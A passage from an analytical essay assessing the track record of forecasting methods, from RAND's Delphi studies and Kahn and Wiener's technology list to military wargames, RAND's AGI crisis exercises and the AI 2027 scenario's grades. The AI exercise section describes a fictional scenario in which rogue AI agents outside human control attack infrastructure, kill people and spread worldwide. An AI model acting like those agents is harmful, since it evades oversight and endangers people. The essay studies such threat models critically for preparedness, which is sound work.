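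Ten years later RAND published a much more severe assessment, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Other organisations had produced hundreds of Delphi studies by then. Sackman examined about 150 of them and compared the method with psychologists' standards for questionnaires. Sackman found that researchers had no consistent definition of an expert, and that the experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laypeople's. Participants gave snap judgements on complicated matters, and researchers seldom checked the answers against anything outside the study. Sackman described the agreement that Delphi produces as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

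In the question about personality drugs, a panellist who has answered 2050 and learns that most others expect an earlier date may move because the others' reasons are good, or because standing alone is uncomfortable. The published median looks the same in both cases, so readers can't rule out conformity or treat the panellists' final answers as independent.

Sackman advised governments and companies to drop conventional Delphi until someone had validated it. The evidence did not fully justify this advice, because Sackman had not compared Delphi with other ways of forecasting and accepted that the unreliability of most Delphi results was "suggested, but not proven". Delphi was meant to avoid meetings at which everyone defers to the most senior person, and even a poor questionnaire may be better than such a meeting. Gordon and Helmer had made much the same defence in 1964, arguing that most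 objections to Delphi apply even more strongly to less systematic uses of expert judgement.

### *The Year 2000*

The best-known technology forecasts of the period are in *The Year 2000* (1967), which Kahn and Wiener wrote at the Hudson Institute after Kahn had left RAND. The book belongs to RAND's record only in the sense that Kahn had learned his trade there.

Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the twentieth century. Richard Albright scored the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Eight judges with scientific, industrial and academic experience graded each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45% met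 that standard. The judges gave high marks to the pervasive use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts received at home. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining received some of the worst grades.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields. Albright asks whether Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, made computing easier to predict. If so, forecasts of what software can do with the chips may not be as accurate. The Delphi panel's date for a machine with a high IQ was much too early.

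Whether 45% is a poor score depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that one could find responsible opinion that each innovation was very likely, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen, which would make them hugely overconfident.

The sentence could also mean only that they thought most of the items likely. Muehlhauser argues against this reading by pointing to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they thought everything on the first list was likelier than everything on the second, they must have given each item on the first a chance above 83%. Muehlhauser also considers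 a gentler reading, in which a "great likelihood" could be as low as 65%. Even then, about 60 of the 100 should have come true. The case that they were overconfident therefore seems good, though it is uncertain by how much.

Muehlhauser also notes that some forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were so vague that the judges could hardly agree on them. He adds that nobody in 1967 asked other experts to rate the same 100 innovations, so the score has no baseline. A 30% score on bold forecasts could reflect far more skill than a 90% score on safe ones.

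The Delphi study provides a limited baseline for comparison with Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. RAND's weapons panel expected effective ground-based missile defence by 1984, and Albright's judges ranked a similar forecast by Kahn and Wiener among the four worst. But RAND's science panel was rightly more cautious than Kahn and Wiener about long-duration coma, an idea close to human hibernation, which it expected well after 2000.

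### From predictions to robust plans

By 2003 some RAND researchers had stopped trying to predict the distant future. Lempert and colleagues argue that any small set of stories about it is bound to be wrong, and that analysts should instead look for actions that would work acceptably in most futures. This approach became known as robust decision making. Lempert and Popper trace it to the early 1990s, when they were working separately on climate change and on the former communist economies of eastern Europe. They intend it for problems where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are or which outcomes are best.

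The river town's council could use it for the flood wall. It would first make four lists:

- things it can't control, such as rainfall and the dam upstream
- actions it could take, such as raising the wall
- ways of judging the result, such as cost and lives lost
- relationships that connect the other three, usually in the form of a computer model of the river.

The computer combines these into hundreds or even millions of scenarios, each pairing one guess about how the world works with one plan. The analysts choose a promising plan and have the computer search for futures in which the plan does badly compared with the alternatives. They use those failures to improve the plan, then search again. Finally, they describe the futures in which it could still fail, and the council decides whether to accept that risk.

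The removable barriers were robust because they never cost much more than the best plan for the same future. Analysts call that extra cost regret. Costs and regrets in this new example are in millions.

| Plan | River stays the same | River rises slowly | River rises fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 30 | 18 |
| Raise the wall now | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Lay foundations now, build if the river passes a set mark | 3 | 9 | 14 | 3 |

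Laying foundations is never the cheapest choice, but it costs at most 3 million more than the cheapest. It does well because the council can wait to see what the river does. Lempert and colleagues report that robust plans are often adaptive in this way.

Their example was economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. They tested continuing as before, slightly speeding up environmental policy, and a crash effort, and found that no fixed policy was robust. A plan built around an environmental target did better until a computer search turned up futures in which it failed badly. They ended with a "safety valve" plan, which set ten-year environmental milestones but let governments relax them if the cost grew too high. This plan performed well on four measures of success across a wide range of futures. They then asked colleagues to imagine surprises and tested the plan against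 those too.

### Judging a method that makes no forecast

Critics can test a robust plan even though it gives them no date to check. Lempert and colleagues hope that the set of scenarios will include one close enough to what happens, and anyone can check later whether it did. Having many scenarios doesn't guarantee a close match. In their example, one simple model called Wonderland generated all the scenarios, so an error in the model could affect every run. Shell's 2026 scenarios similarly all share an assumption about gas.

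Critics can also compare the plan's result with that of the plan the decision maker would otherwise have chosen. One case proves little, because a precaution can be sensible even if it is never needed. If the river never rises, the town will have spent 3 million on unused foundations, but people also reasonably insure houses that never burn down. If the method works, organisations that use it should, over many decisions, suffer fewer disasters, or pay less to avoid them, than similar organisations that rely on forecasts. A quicker test would give two groups of analysts only what was known in 1972, ask one for a robust energy plan and the other for a plan based on a forecast, and work out how each plan would have fared. The fisheries experiment by Gong, Lempert and colleagues shows that scenarios can lead people to choose robust plans, but it does not show that those people later do better.

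Analysts with a stake in the result can also influence it by leaving plans or futures off the lists. If the firm that builds flood walls omitted the foundations plan from the table, raising the wall at once would have the smallest maximum regret, 10 million against 18 million. The arithmetic would be correct, and the comparison would look neutral. Readers of such a study should look for missing plans as carefully as for missing futures.

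Lempert and colleagues offered their example as a demonstration, not as advice on environmental policy. The model was simple, and a small group of RAND experts stood in for the people the policies would affect.

### Whether sponsors shaped the forecasts

There are reasons to suspect that the US Air Force, RAND's original sponsor, influenced the Delphi study. Two of the six panels dealt with war and weapons, and just over half the respondents were RAND staff or consultants. The war panel ranked 42 proposals for preventing war, with a build-up of Western conventional forces at or near the top and unilateral steps towards disarmament at the bottom. The study also predicted missile defence too early, which would have suited people who wanted to build it.

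Other answers fit this suspicion poorly. The space panel's median date for a crewed bombardment fleet in orbit was 2500, and its median answer for a military force on the Moon was "never". Those forecasts would not have helped an air force that hoped for a larger role in space. The errors on fusion power and population had no obvious connection with the Air Force's budget. The simplest test would be to compare the answers of the 42 respondents from RAND with those of the 40 outsiders, but Gordon and Helmer published only combined figures.

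Sackman's report is better evidence of independence, because it attacked a method that RAND had invented and the Air Force paid for it. Sackman thanked a colleague for insisting on a more balanced approach, but stated that the final judgement was free of constraints. Neither the report nor the space forecasts rule out influence on RAND's other work, much of which was secret.

Sponsors have a clearer effect on which questions RAND studies. Frederick Pardee, who wanted people to think further ahead, paid for most of the 2003 study with a gift. The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also contributed. A study with this funding was unlikely to conclude that long-term planning was hopeless, but readers can examine its reasoning for themselves.

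### Exercises on AI crises

In 2025 and 2026 RAND published reports on exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Girven, writing for RAND, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations. Unlike RAND's wargames about the Baltic, these exercises have no opposing team. The participants play one government's senior officials, and the organisers decide what happens to them.

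*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario that began in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, players advised the US president after a fictional cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere.

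Smith and colleagues report that players wanted above all to know who had attacked. They favoured preparing for a conflict over Taiwan if the attacker was China, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they could hardly do both. They also wanted faster analysis of AI systems, tougher infrastructure and a response plan written in advance. Some measures, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres, were worth taking whoever was to blame, which makes them robust in Lempert's sense.

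The exercise usefully reveals that clash between responses, which an official might not notice until a real crisis. It is much weaker evidence that identifying the attacker matters more than other problems, because the organisers hid the attacker's identity and then asked what the players needed to know. They also set out to learn which capabilities players wished they had, so they were almost certain to end up with a list of missing ones. The sessions can't show that a rogue AI attack is likely, since the organisers wrote it into the story. Smith and colleagues don't claim that they can, and they call AGI hypothetical and say it is unclear how a loss of control might come about.

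The later exercises were larger or involved more senior people. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants on the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. The players' top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet ministers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a model from a company that the government had publicly backed, and ministers had to rely on the company's own account of the risks. The officials asked for independent experts who could test such models, and for agreed rules on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis.

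Officials in three countries reached similar conclusions, which is some evidence that the gaps are real, although all three groups were given the same scenario. The researchers recorded what participants said they needed, not whether the exercise improved anyone's decisions.

Donors to the Robot Insurgency work include Jaan Tallinn, Longview, Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Muehlhauser evaluated *The Year 2000*. Several also fund other work on the dangers of advanced AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, but they still choose which exercises to pay for, and officials who attend spend their two hours on AI rather than on another danger.

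RAND could vary the story to find out how much its findings depend on it. It could tell half the groups from the start who was behind the attack, or give some groups a scenario about an ordinary criminal attack with no AI involved. If those groups asked for the same capabilities as the others, the case for building those capabilities would not rest on the threat of a rogue AI.

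## The record of military wargames

A full wargame, unlike RAND's AI exercises, has opposing teams, so its outcome looks more like a test result than a story. Armies and navies have played wargames for two hundred years, and officials cite them in arguments about plans and budgets.

### How a wargame reaches its result

*Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming* (Caffrey, 2000) traces modern wargaming to Baron von Reisswitz, a Prussian official who built a model of real terrain in 1811 and used blocks for the troops. Players gave orders to an umpire, who moved the blocks, looked up the likely casualties in tables, rolled dice to settle the exact number, and told each player only what a commander in that position would know.

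Most wargames still have starting assumptions, players, rules and umpires, and any of these can decide the outcome. Suppose the river town's government wants to know whether it could seize the dam upstream in a crisis. Before play begins, the designer decides how many troops each country has and how much warning the defenders get. The attackers send a battalion to the dam, and the defenders blow up a bridge. The umpire gives the battalion a 40% chance of getting across and rolls the dice. The roll succeeds, and the attackers have the dam by evening. If the designer had allowed two more days of warning, the defenders would have had tanks there, and the attackers would have lost despite making the same choices.

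Games differ in how closely the umpires have to follow the rules. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls a game "rigidly assessed" if written rules settle every movement, sighting and battle. If the rules represent combat well, an analyst can work backwards from the outcome to the decisions that caused it. In a "freely assessed" game, the umpires decide these things by judgement. They may decide what situation the sponsor needs for the next stage, then work out which battles could have produced it. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, thinks such games can expose flaws in a plan but cannot show who would win.

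Rubel thinks even a good game gives only "indicative" knowledge. It can suggest that one thing might cause another, but people then have to judge whether it would in a real war. Some results are firmer because they don't depend on the simulation. In one homeland security game, a state's emergency managers learned that they had to formally request federal help after a disaster, which was also true outside the game. Murphy (2017) argues in *Wargames & the Scientific Method* that games can test hypotheses as well as suggest them. That is easiest to accept when organisers run the same game many times and change one condition, but they usually run a game only once.

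CNA's *Wargame Pathologies*, a guide for the Naval War College, describes how each element of a wargame can fail. An umpire may read the wrong table, or a screen may show a ship in the wrong place. The Red team, which plays the enemy, may lose interest if the umpires keep forbidding its best moves. Players also take more risks than real commanders because nobody dies and nothing comes after the last turn. Rubel notes that in Cold War games, Blue teams, who play the home side, often lost their amphibious ships by leaving them exposed.

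Dice can also make a single game misleading. In a board game that Rubel describes, a small Red force could hit the much larger Blue fleet only by rolling a one or two on a ten-sided die. It did so five times in a row and crippled the fleet. The chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. Playing the battle a thousand times on a computer would show how rare the result was, but players of a single game see only that result. Luck can also hide a plan's flaws, which is easier to miss. A plan that would fail 30% of the time has a 70% chance of succeeding in one game and a 34% chance of succeeding in three out of three.

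### Three games before the First World War

In 1905 British and German officers separately gamed a German attack on France through Belgium. Wargamers have told stories about both games ever since. Halstead's *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars* compares those stories with the work of military historians.

Major General James Grierson, who organised the British game, wanted the army to prepare for a war in Europe. In the scenario, French fortresses had held up the Germans for months, and the Germans then sent about seven corps through Belgium. British troops needed at least three weeks to reach Belgium. Over nine turns the Germans pushed the Belgian army north, until the British and Belgians attacked the German flank and took the town of Ciney. The game's director ruled that the attackers could not have held the town, but that the attack would have thrown German supplies into chaos.

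The attack through Belgium was part of this game's scenario, so the players could not have discovered it, although the British Ministry of Defence's wargaming handbook credits the game with anticipating Germany's real plan. The scenario was also wrong about the timing, since the Germans entered Belgium in the first days of the war, in August 1914. Halstead cites the historian John Gooch, who found that the game left the army believing it would have plenty of time, a belief that took years to correct. Officers may have already believed this, but they had no reason to treat it as a finding.

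Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German General Staff, tested his own plan by commanding the German side in several games against his best officers. They prepared four possible French counterattacks, tried three, then revised the French plans for another round. This was much more rigorous than a single game, although the historian Gerhard Gross argues that Schlieffen deliberately left out the French response he thought most dangerous. The plan succeeded in the game but failed in 1914, when his successor used it while also fighting Russia. Schlieffen had assumed a war against France alone, so the failure doesn't show that the game was wrong.

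The Russian General Staff held its game in Kiev in April 1914 to persuade its own generals to accept a new war plan that many of them disliked. The plan concentrated on Austria-Hungary but also called for an invasion of East Prussia. One critic, Nikolai Kliuev, had already lost his post as chief of staff in Warsaw. The organisers stated that the game was to demonstrate the "correctness" of the plan. In the game, the Russian First Army came close to defeat on the German front. It recovered only after British troops landed in France and the umpires moved three of the five German corps out of East Prussia. The plan worked against Austria, and Russian armies were encircling the enemy around Lemberg, now Lviv, when the game ended.

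Four months later the Germans destroyed one of the two Russian armies that invaded East Prussia. Halstead shows that the Kiev game never tested the campaign that went wrong, although wargamers often claim that the generals ignored a warning from it. The game began with a German attack and ended with the Russians starting a successful invasion. It was roughly right about Austria, where the Russians did take Lemberg in September 1914, but misleading about Germany, where the organisers had intervened to rescue the plan.

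In 1911 the Russian war minister planned a large wargame to test the war plan and judge senior officers. The tsar's cousin, who commanded the St Petersburg district, had it cancelled because he did not want generals to sit "examinations". A list of past games leaves out games like this one, which someone powerful prevented.

Caffrey describes a cruder kind of influence in Germany. Kaiser Wilhelm II would announce the perfect battle plan at the start, everyone wanted to be on his team, and his side always won. Decades earlier, Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, had asked the most junior officer to speak first so that nobody could just agree with a superior. Schlieffen and the Russian General Staff did not need players to defer to them because they controlled the scenario.

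### Nimitz's claim and Japan's rehearsal for Midway

The best-known claim for the accuracy of wargames comes from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. Between the wars, students at the Naval War College in Newport had played out a war with Japan many times. In a 1950 speech there, Nimitz recalled that they had done so in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze attacks. Murphy, who defends wargaming, concedes that Nimitz exaggerated somewhat.

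Curry (2020), in *Professional wargaming*, shows that the claim was considerably exaggerated. Curry, who collects and republishes old military games, compared the college's 1936 rules with what happened in the Pacific and found several discrepancies. One concerned the Japanese Long Lance torpedo, which could travel about as far as a cruiser's guns could fire. The Americans did not realise this until 1943, and blamed submarines when the torpedoes hit their cruisers. American intelligence had missed the weapon, so the college could not have written rules for it, but it was still a surprise. Many of the college's scenarios also differed from the actual war.

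Nimitz was complimenting his hosts, and the number of games makes his claim less impressive. If officers play a war in enough different ways, almost any outcome will resemble one of the games. Rubel gives better evidence of the games' value. The games repeatedly indicated that a fleet sailing from Hawaii to relieve the Philippines would need bases on the way, in the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana Islands. Many officers, including the players' superiors, preferred to sail straight there, and their view prevailed until the mid-1930s. During the war, American forces did capture bases in the Marshalls and Marianas, as the games had suggested they would need to.

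Japan's naval staff rehearsed its attack on Midway shortly before the battle in June 1942. In the game, American bombers from the island sank a Japanese aircraft carrier, and the umpires returned it to play. Rubel thinks the umpires were right, although historians have often cited their decision as proof of Japanese arrogance. The hit came from a lucky roll for bombers flying level, which in practice almost never hit moving ships and hit no carriers in the real battle.

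Rubel finds a more serious failure elsewhere in the rehearsal, where the staff did not act on a warning that proved correct. Someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers while their aircraft were attacking Midway. The plan depended on surprise and there was no time to write another, so the staff ignored the question and did not even order more searches in that direction. American carriers were waiting there, and they sank four Japanese carriers. Rubel relies on a book by Mitsuo Fuchida, an officer in the defeated force who had his own reasons to blame the planners, so the account may be inaccurate.

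### Two American games at the turn of the century

The Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000 tested whether computer networks would help commanders win by deciding faster. A small group of experts played the national leadership. They made quick, aggressive decisions under pressure from the game's directors, which allowed the Blue commanders to strike first and win easily. The official report praised fast networked command. Rubel, who watched the game, considers that conclusion invalid because no real government would have decided so quickly. By pressing for quick decisions, the directors had removed the delay that might have made the networks much less useful.

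In Millennium Challenge 2002, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played an enemy in the Persian Gulf who resembled Saddam Hussein. Halldale's *Gaming the Wargames* (2021) reports that the exercise cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members. Van Riper expected the Americans to strike first, so he attacked before they could, with low-flying aircraft and civilian speedboats full of explosives. He sank 19 American ships in about ten minutes.

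The organisers put the ships back and carried on. This was defensible, since they had thousands of people in place and other things to test, and sending everyone home would have wasted the money. But Van Riper gave up command, complaining that they had then restricted what Red could do so that Blue would win. Blue's later success is therefore weak evidence that the American concepts would have worked against an enemy free to choose its own tactics. The opening attack is better evidence, because it revealed a weakness the organisers had not planned to reveal. It doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed, because it happened only once and in a simulation.

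### RAND's Baltic games and the war in Ukraine

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, RAND ran a series of games about a Russian invasion of the Baltic states. Shlapak and Johnson's *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* describes a map divided into ten-kilometre hexagons, with counters for battalions and air squadrons. RAND analysts and staff from the American armed forces and NATO played both sides, using combat tables drawn partly from computer models. NATO had about a week's warning. In every game Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn, Riga or both within 36 to 60 hours. Tallinn is about 200 kilometres from the border by road, so they would have to average 80 to 130 kilometres a day to reach it in that time.

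NATO had 12 battalions against Russia's 22, and seven of the 12 were lightly equipped Estonian and Latvian units. It had no main battle tanks in the field. The designers also assumed that Polish troops would stay to defend Poland, and that each Russian brigade in the region could send one battalion group ready to fight. In further games, NATO avoided a quick defeat with about seven brigades in place, three of them heavily armoured. Shlapak and Johnson put the running cost of the three armoured brigades and their supporting units at $2.7 billion a year. Buying all their equipment new would cost up to $13 billion, but the Army already owned much of it.

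In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and failed to take Kyiv. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* concludes that experts had "grossly overestimated" Russia's military and dismissed Ukraine's chances of resisting. It is hard to tell from the invasion whether the Baltic games made the same mistake, because Ukraine had a much larger army than the Baltic states, which had roughly one light infantry brigade each. Russian troops also reached the edge of Kyiv within about two days, which is close to what the Baltic games measured. They could not capture the city, but Shlapak and Johnson had left open whether the Baltic capitals would fight.

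Others made stronger claims about the result. The Helsinki Commission, a US government body whose guests played the game themselves, reported that Russia could probably take all three Baltic capitals within 60 hours. Regnier, a critic of the games' influence, describes the countries as falling within 36 hours. Shlapak and Johnson had reported that Russian forces reached the outskirts of only two capitals, which is far short of taking them.

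The war in Ukraine casts doubt on the numbers used in the games. RAND gave each unit a combat score and adjusted it for training, supply and other factors. If Russia's scores were too high, the error affected every game, and changing the players would not have revealed it. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) reports that RAND staff who had designed and run such games met in mid-2022 to re-examine them in light of the war. Few sponsors or designers publicly review their old games, though outsiders would have been more independent judges.

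Curry (2022) reports in *Ukraine 2022* that a simple game designed some weeks before the invasion matched the pace of the real war, while professional games with better intelligence did not. The simple game used historical rates of advance, made fighting in cities slow, left the quality of untried Russian units uncertain and assumed poor Russian logistics. Curry admits that the match could have been chance. Readers also have to take the comparison on trust, because Curry published it three weeks into the war and does not name the other games. All of Curry's players were on the Russian side.

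The Weekly Sift's *Phillips O’Brien’s “War and Power”* (2026) summarises the historian's more general criticism that analysts tend to count each side's starting forces and then play games that end quickly and decisively, although few wars of the past two centuries have ended that way. This fits Rubel's point that players have no reason to save anything for after the last turn. But games don't have to end decisively. In one that the Modern War Institute (2022) described after the invasion had begun, Russia ran out of strength well short of its goals and Ukraine could not drive it out. The game was about half right, since Russia did stall but Ukraine recaptured most of the Kharkiv region that September and the city of Kherson in November.

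### Errors in the rules

Curry's 2020 article examines the rules used in the games. The British War Office's rules of 1896 stated that a frontal cavalry attack on artillery "should not be considered impracticable", four decades after the Charge of the Light Brigade. Declassified Cold War rulebooks published between 1976 and 1984 gave very different odds for what seemed to be the same weapons in the same situation. Only one figure in each row of the table can be right, so the gap between the lowest and the highest shows how wrong at least one rulebook must have been.

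| What the rulebooks estimated | Lowest | Highest | Smallest possible error in the worst rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank combat | 6% | 96% | 45 points |
| Anti-tank guided missile | 26% | 83% | About 29 points |
| Protection from hiding a tank's hull behind a slope | 10% | 42% | 16 points |

An officer who learned tactics from the first rulebook and one who learned from the last would have had opposite ideas about when to open fire. One reason for such errors is that designers use results from firing ranges. Curry cites research by David Rowland that found weapons were about ten times less effective in realistic exercises than on the range, and ten times less effective again in battle.

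Curry also found that the games about a Soviet invasion of western Europe overlooked supply trucks. Before 1973, a Soviet tank division had about 250 supply vehicles, compared with 1,500 by 1980. Curry calculates that until the mid-1970s an invasion would have run out of supplies in three days if NATO had resisted. Curry found no mention of this problem in any of the quoted games or histories, though most games of this kind are still secret or lost.

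Despite these errors, Curry considers wargames invaluable because they train people to make decisions under pressure and help them see a conflict from the other side. The criticism carries extra weight because it comes from a longtime promoter of wargames. The praise needs more checking, because much of it rests on official handbooks and books by other wargamers, and Halstead has shown how often such works exaggerate what past games achieved. The two judgements are compatible, since players can learn a good deal from a game that contains errors, as long as nobody uses it to forecast.

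### Why nobody can give a hit rate

Albright could score Kahn and Wiener's technology forecasts because they had printed a list of them, but nobody has a list of all past wargames. Armies keep many secret and lose or destroy the records of others. The account of Schlieffen's game survived only by chance, in participants' private papers. Games often became famous for reasons that had little to do with how typical they were.

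Even a complete list would be hard to score, because a game explores what happens if people make certain choices, and in the real war they may choose differently. US officers ran eight tabletop games to test plans for Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. When the counteroffensive failed, Ukrainian officials reportedly dismissed the games because "it doesn't work like that now". Wargamers answered that Ukraine had not followed the tested plan. Both may be right, and no one can check how that plan would have turned out. Warnings that are heeded are also hard to score. If games lead NATO to send brigades to the Baltic and Russia stays away, the games may have prevented a war, or Russia may never have meant to attack.

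Counting how often different games agree doesn't help in judging their credibility. Rubel gives the example of a small warship that sinks in two games. In one, the umpires were carefully testing its defences, while in the other they sank it on purpose to see how headquarters handled the bad news. Rubel also describes an organisation that collected experts' comments from many games and gave more weight to those that came up often. The same senior people attended one game after another, so one expert's favourite idea could look like a consensus.

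Researchers could still score parts of future games. Before a war or a field exercise, designers could deposit their estimates of marching speed, supply use and hit rates with an independent archive, which would release them later. Comparing the estimates with what happened would show which designers' numbers to trust, though not whether a game's predicted winner was right.

### Wargames in arguments over plans and money

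Rubel writes that many US government bodies use wargames to get a wide range of people to "buy into" a concept, and that sponsors interpret the results with budgets and cherished doctrines in mind. Contractors who run games hope for more work, so they have a reason to tell sponsors what they want to hear. Rubel recommends having the games run by military colleges whose staff cannot lose their jobs over an unwelcome result. That is sensible, but Rubel was running a department at one of those colleges and so had an interest in recommending them.

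Using wargames for advocacy is an old practice, though wargamers, like other advocates, sometimes overstate their influence. Caffrey says that games influenced the US Navy's budget in 1894 and 1896, and that one in 1895 was decisive in persuading Congress to pay for the Cape Cod Canal. The canal example is doubtful, since a private company built the canal and opened it in 1914.

Professional wargamers examined deliberate deception in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017). They argue that the real opposite of a good game is one that looks valid but misleads a decision maker. Some people rig games to advance their careers or harm a rival service. Others sincerely believe they already know the answer and rig games to keep out contrary evidence. They note that scientific fraud tends to occur where people think they know the answer, are under career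 pressure and work in a field where others can't exactly repeat their experiments. All three conditions apply to wargaming, though they point out that risk factors don't prove guilt.

Its remedies are that Blue must be able to lose, that sponsors should play the enemy but never play Blue or umpire, and that independent reviewers should examine the game from its assumptions to its final report. Schlieffen's game would have broken the rule about sponsors, because he commanded the German side in a trial of his own plan.

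The Baltic games show how hard it is to judge a sponsor's influence from outside. The analyst Michael Kofman suggested that RAND was pleading for a bigger army. *In Defense of a Wargame* (Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues, 2016) replies that RAND began the games to settle an internal argument, and that the Army, the Air Force and other Pentagon offices became sponsors later. It adds that the recommendation was about where to station existing troops, not how many to have. This answers the charge about motives well, but the original report also estimated the cost of three new armoured brigades for the US Army and suggested new headquarters in Europe, so the Army stood to gain from the findings whoever had started the work.

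Kofman also objected that Russia was unlikely to attack NATO. Mueller and colleagues accept that an attack was improbable, but argue that it would do so much damage that deterring it was worth the price. A wargame cannot settle whether they are right, because its scenario assumed the invasion. At $2.7 billion a year, the brigades would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly risk of war by one percentage point and a war would cost at least $270 billion. If they cut the risk by only a hundredth of a point, the war would have to cost at least $27 trillion. World Politics Review reports that high estimates of Russian strength, like RAND's, informed NATO's decision to station more troops in the Baltic states.

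When the RAND team tested the stronger NATO force, it also made the Russian force 60% to 80% larger to allow for Moscow's likely response. By its own account, the team told officials this in briefings but left it out of the public report. Including it would have strengthened the team's argument, but the public could not have known that.

Secrecy makes selective release easy. Suppose a navy wants money for a new ship that helps Blue win 70% of games. If the navy runs six games, there is an 88% chance that Blue loses at least one. Officials could then describe only the victories to legislators, and everything they said would be true. Defenders of secrecy reply that publishing every game would help the enemy and could cause a diplomatic crisis. These dangers are real; Russian intelligence, for example, obtained German wargames and mobilisation plans before 1914. A navy could address most of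 this objection by telling a legislature's cleared staff how many games it had run and how many Blue had lost.

Defenders also have a fair case for scripted endings. A game meant to train a headquarters to handle losses needs some losses, and umpires who impose them deceive nobody if everyone knows the purpose. Scripting becomes misleading when someone later presents the outcome as a discovery.

### Shell, RAND and wargames side by side

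Shell's planners and RAND's panels named prices and dates, so later readers could find their mistakes. Wargamers usually make less specific claims, and their sponsors control more of the evidence. In all three fields, many evaluators had worked in the field or for the organisation they were judging. These insiders were often harsh critics, but they also chose which cases to examine.

| | Shell's scenarios | RAND's forecasts and Kahn's later work | Military wargames |
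|---|---|---|---|
| What supporters claimed | Shell foresaw the 1973 oil crisis | Careful questioning of experts could date future events | Games prepared the US Navy for almost everything in the Pacific war |
| Who kept the score | Former planners, Shell itself and historians | RAND researchers, and a panel of judges for Kahn and Wiener's list | Mostly wargamers and military colleges, with some historians |
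| What they scored | Oil prices, energy trends and a few investments | Selected dated forecasts and a list of 100 innovations | Rulebooks, scenarios and well-known games |
| Result | Right about the break in supply, too low on price | Most of the selected forecasts for 2000 failed; about 45% of the innovations arrived | No hit rate; large errors in the rules and some sound warnings |
| How sponsors used the work | To guide investment and advise governments | To inform long-range planning | To train officers, test plans and win support for plans and spending |

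## AI scenarios checked against events

*AI 2027* contains many dated figures that anyone can check later, which wargame designers seldom publish. By December 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors had twenty months of events to compare with the story. They have graded it several times, and outsiders have tried to grade it too.

### The authors' own grades

In a February 2026 review for the AI Futures Project, Lifland and Kokotajlo scored each measurable prediction for 2025 by how fast events had moved compared with the scenario, so 50% means half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65% and judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

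| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The forecast missed most clearly on the coding benchmark. The best score was 72% at the start and rose only 2.5 percentage points by mid-2025, instead of the predicted 13.

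The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If each prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead weighted each category equally, which gives 58% to 66%. To see why the two methods differ, suppose that seven predictions about computing power all have a pace of 95%, and that four other categories contain two predictions each, all at 55%. The average is then 74% over the 15 predictions but 63% over the five categories.

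They argue that the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, so seven predictions about computing power should not dominate the result. That is a good reason, and they deserve credit for choosing the method that lowered their own grade.

The grade for one prediction depends on whether progress is compared with the forecasting model or with a published graph that misrepresented it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of coding task that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Progress on this "time horizon" ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 forecasting model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. But the published graph showed a steeper curve by mistake, and against that curve the pace was only 0.66. The higher figure is a fair grade for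 the forecasting model, but the lower one is fairer to people who had seen only the graph, because it had led them to expect faster progress.

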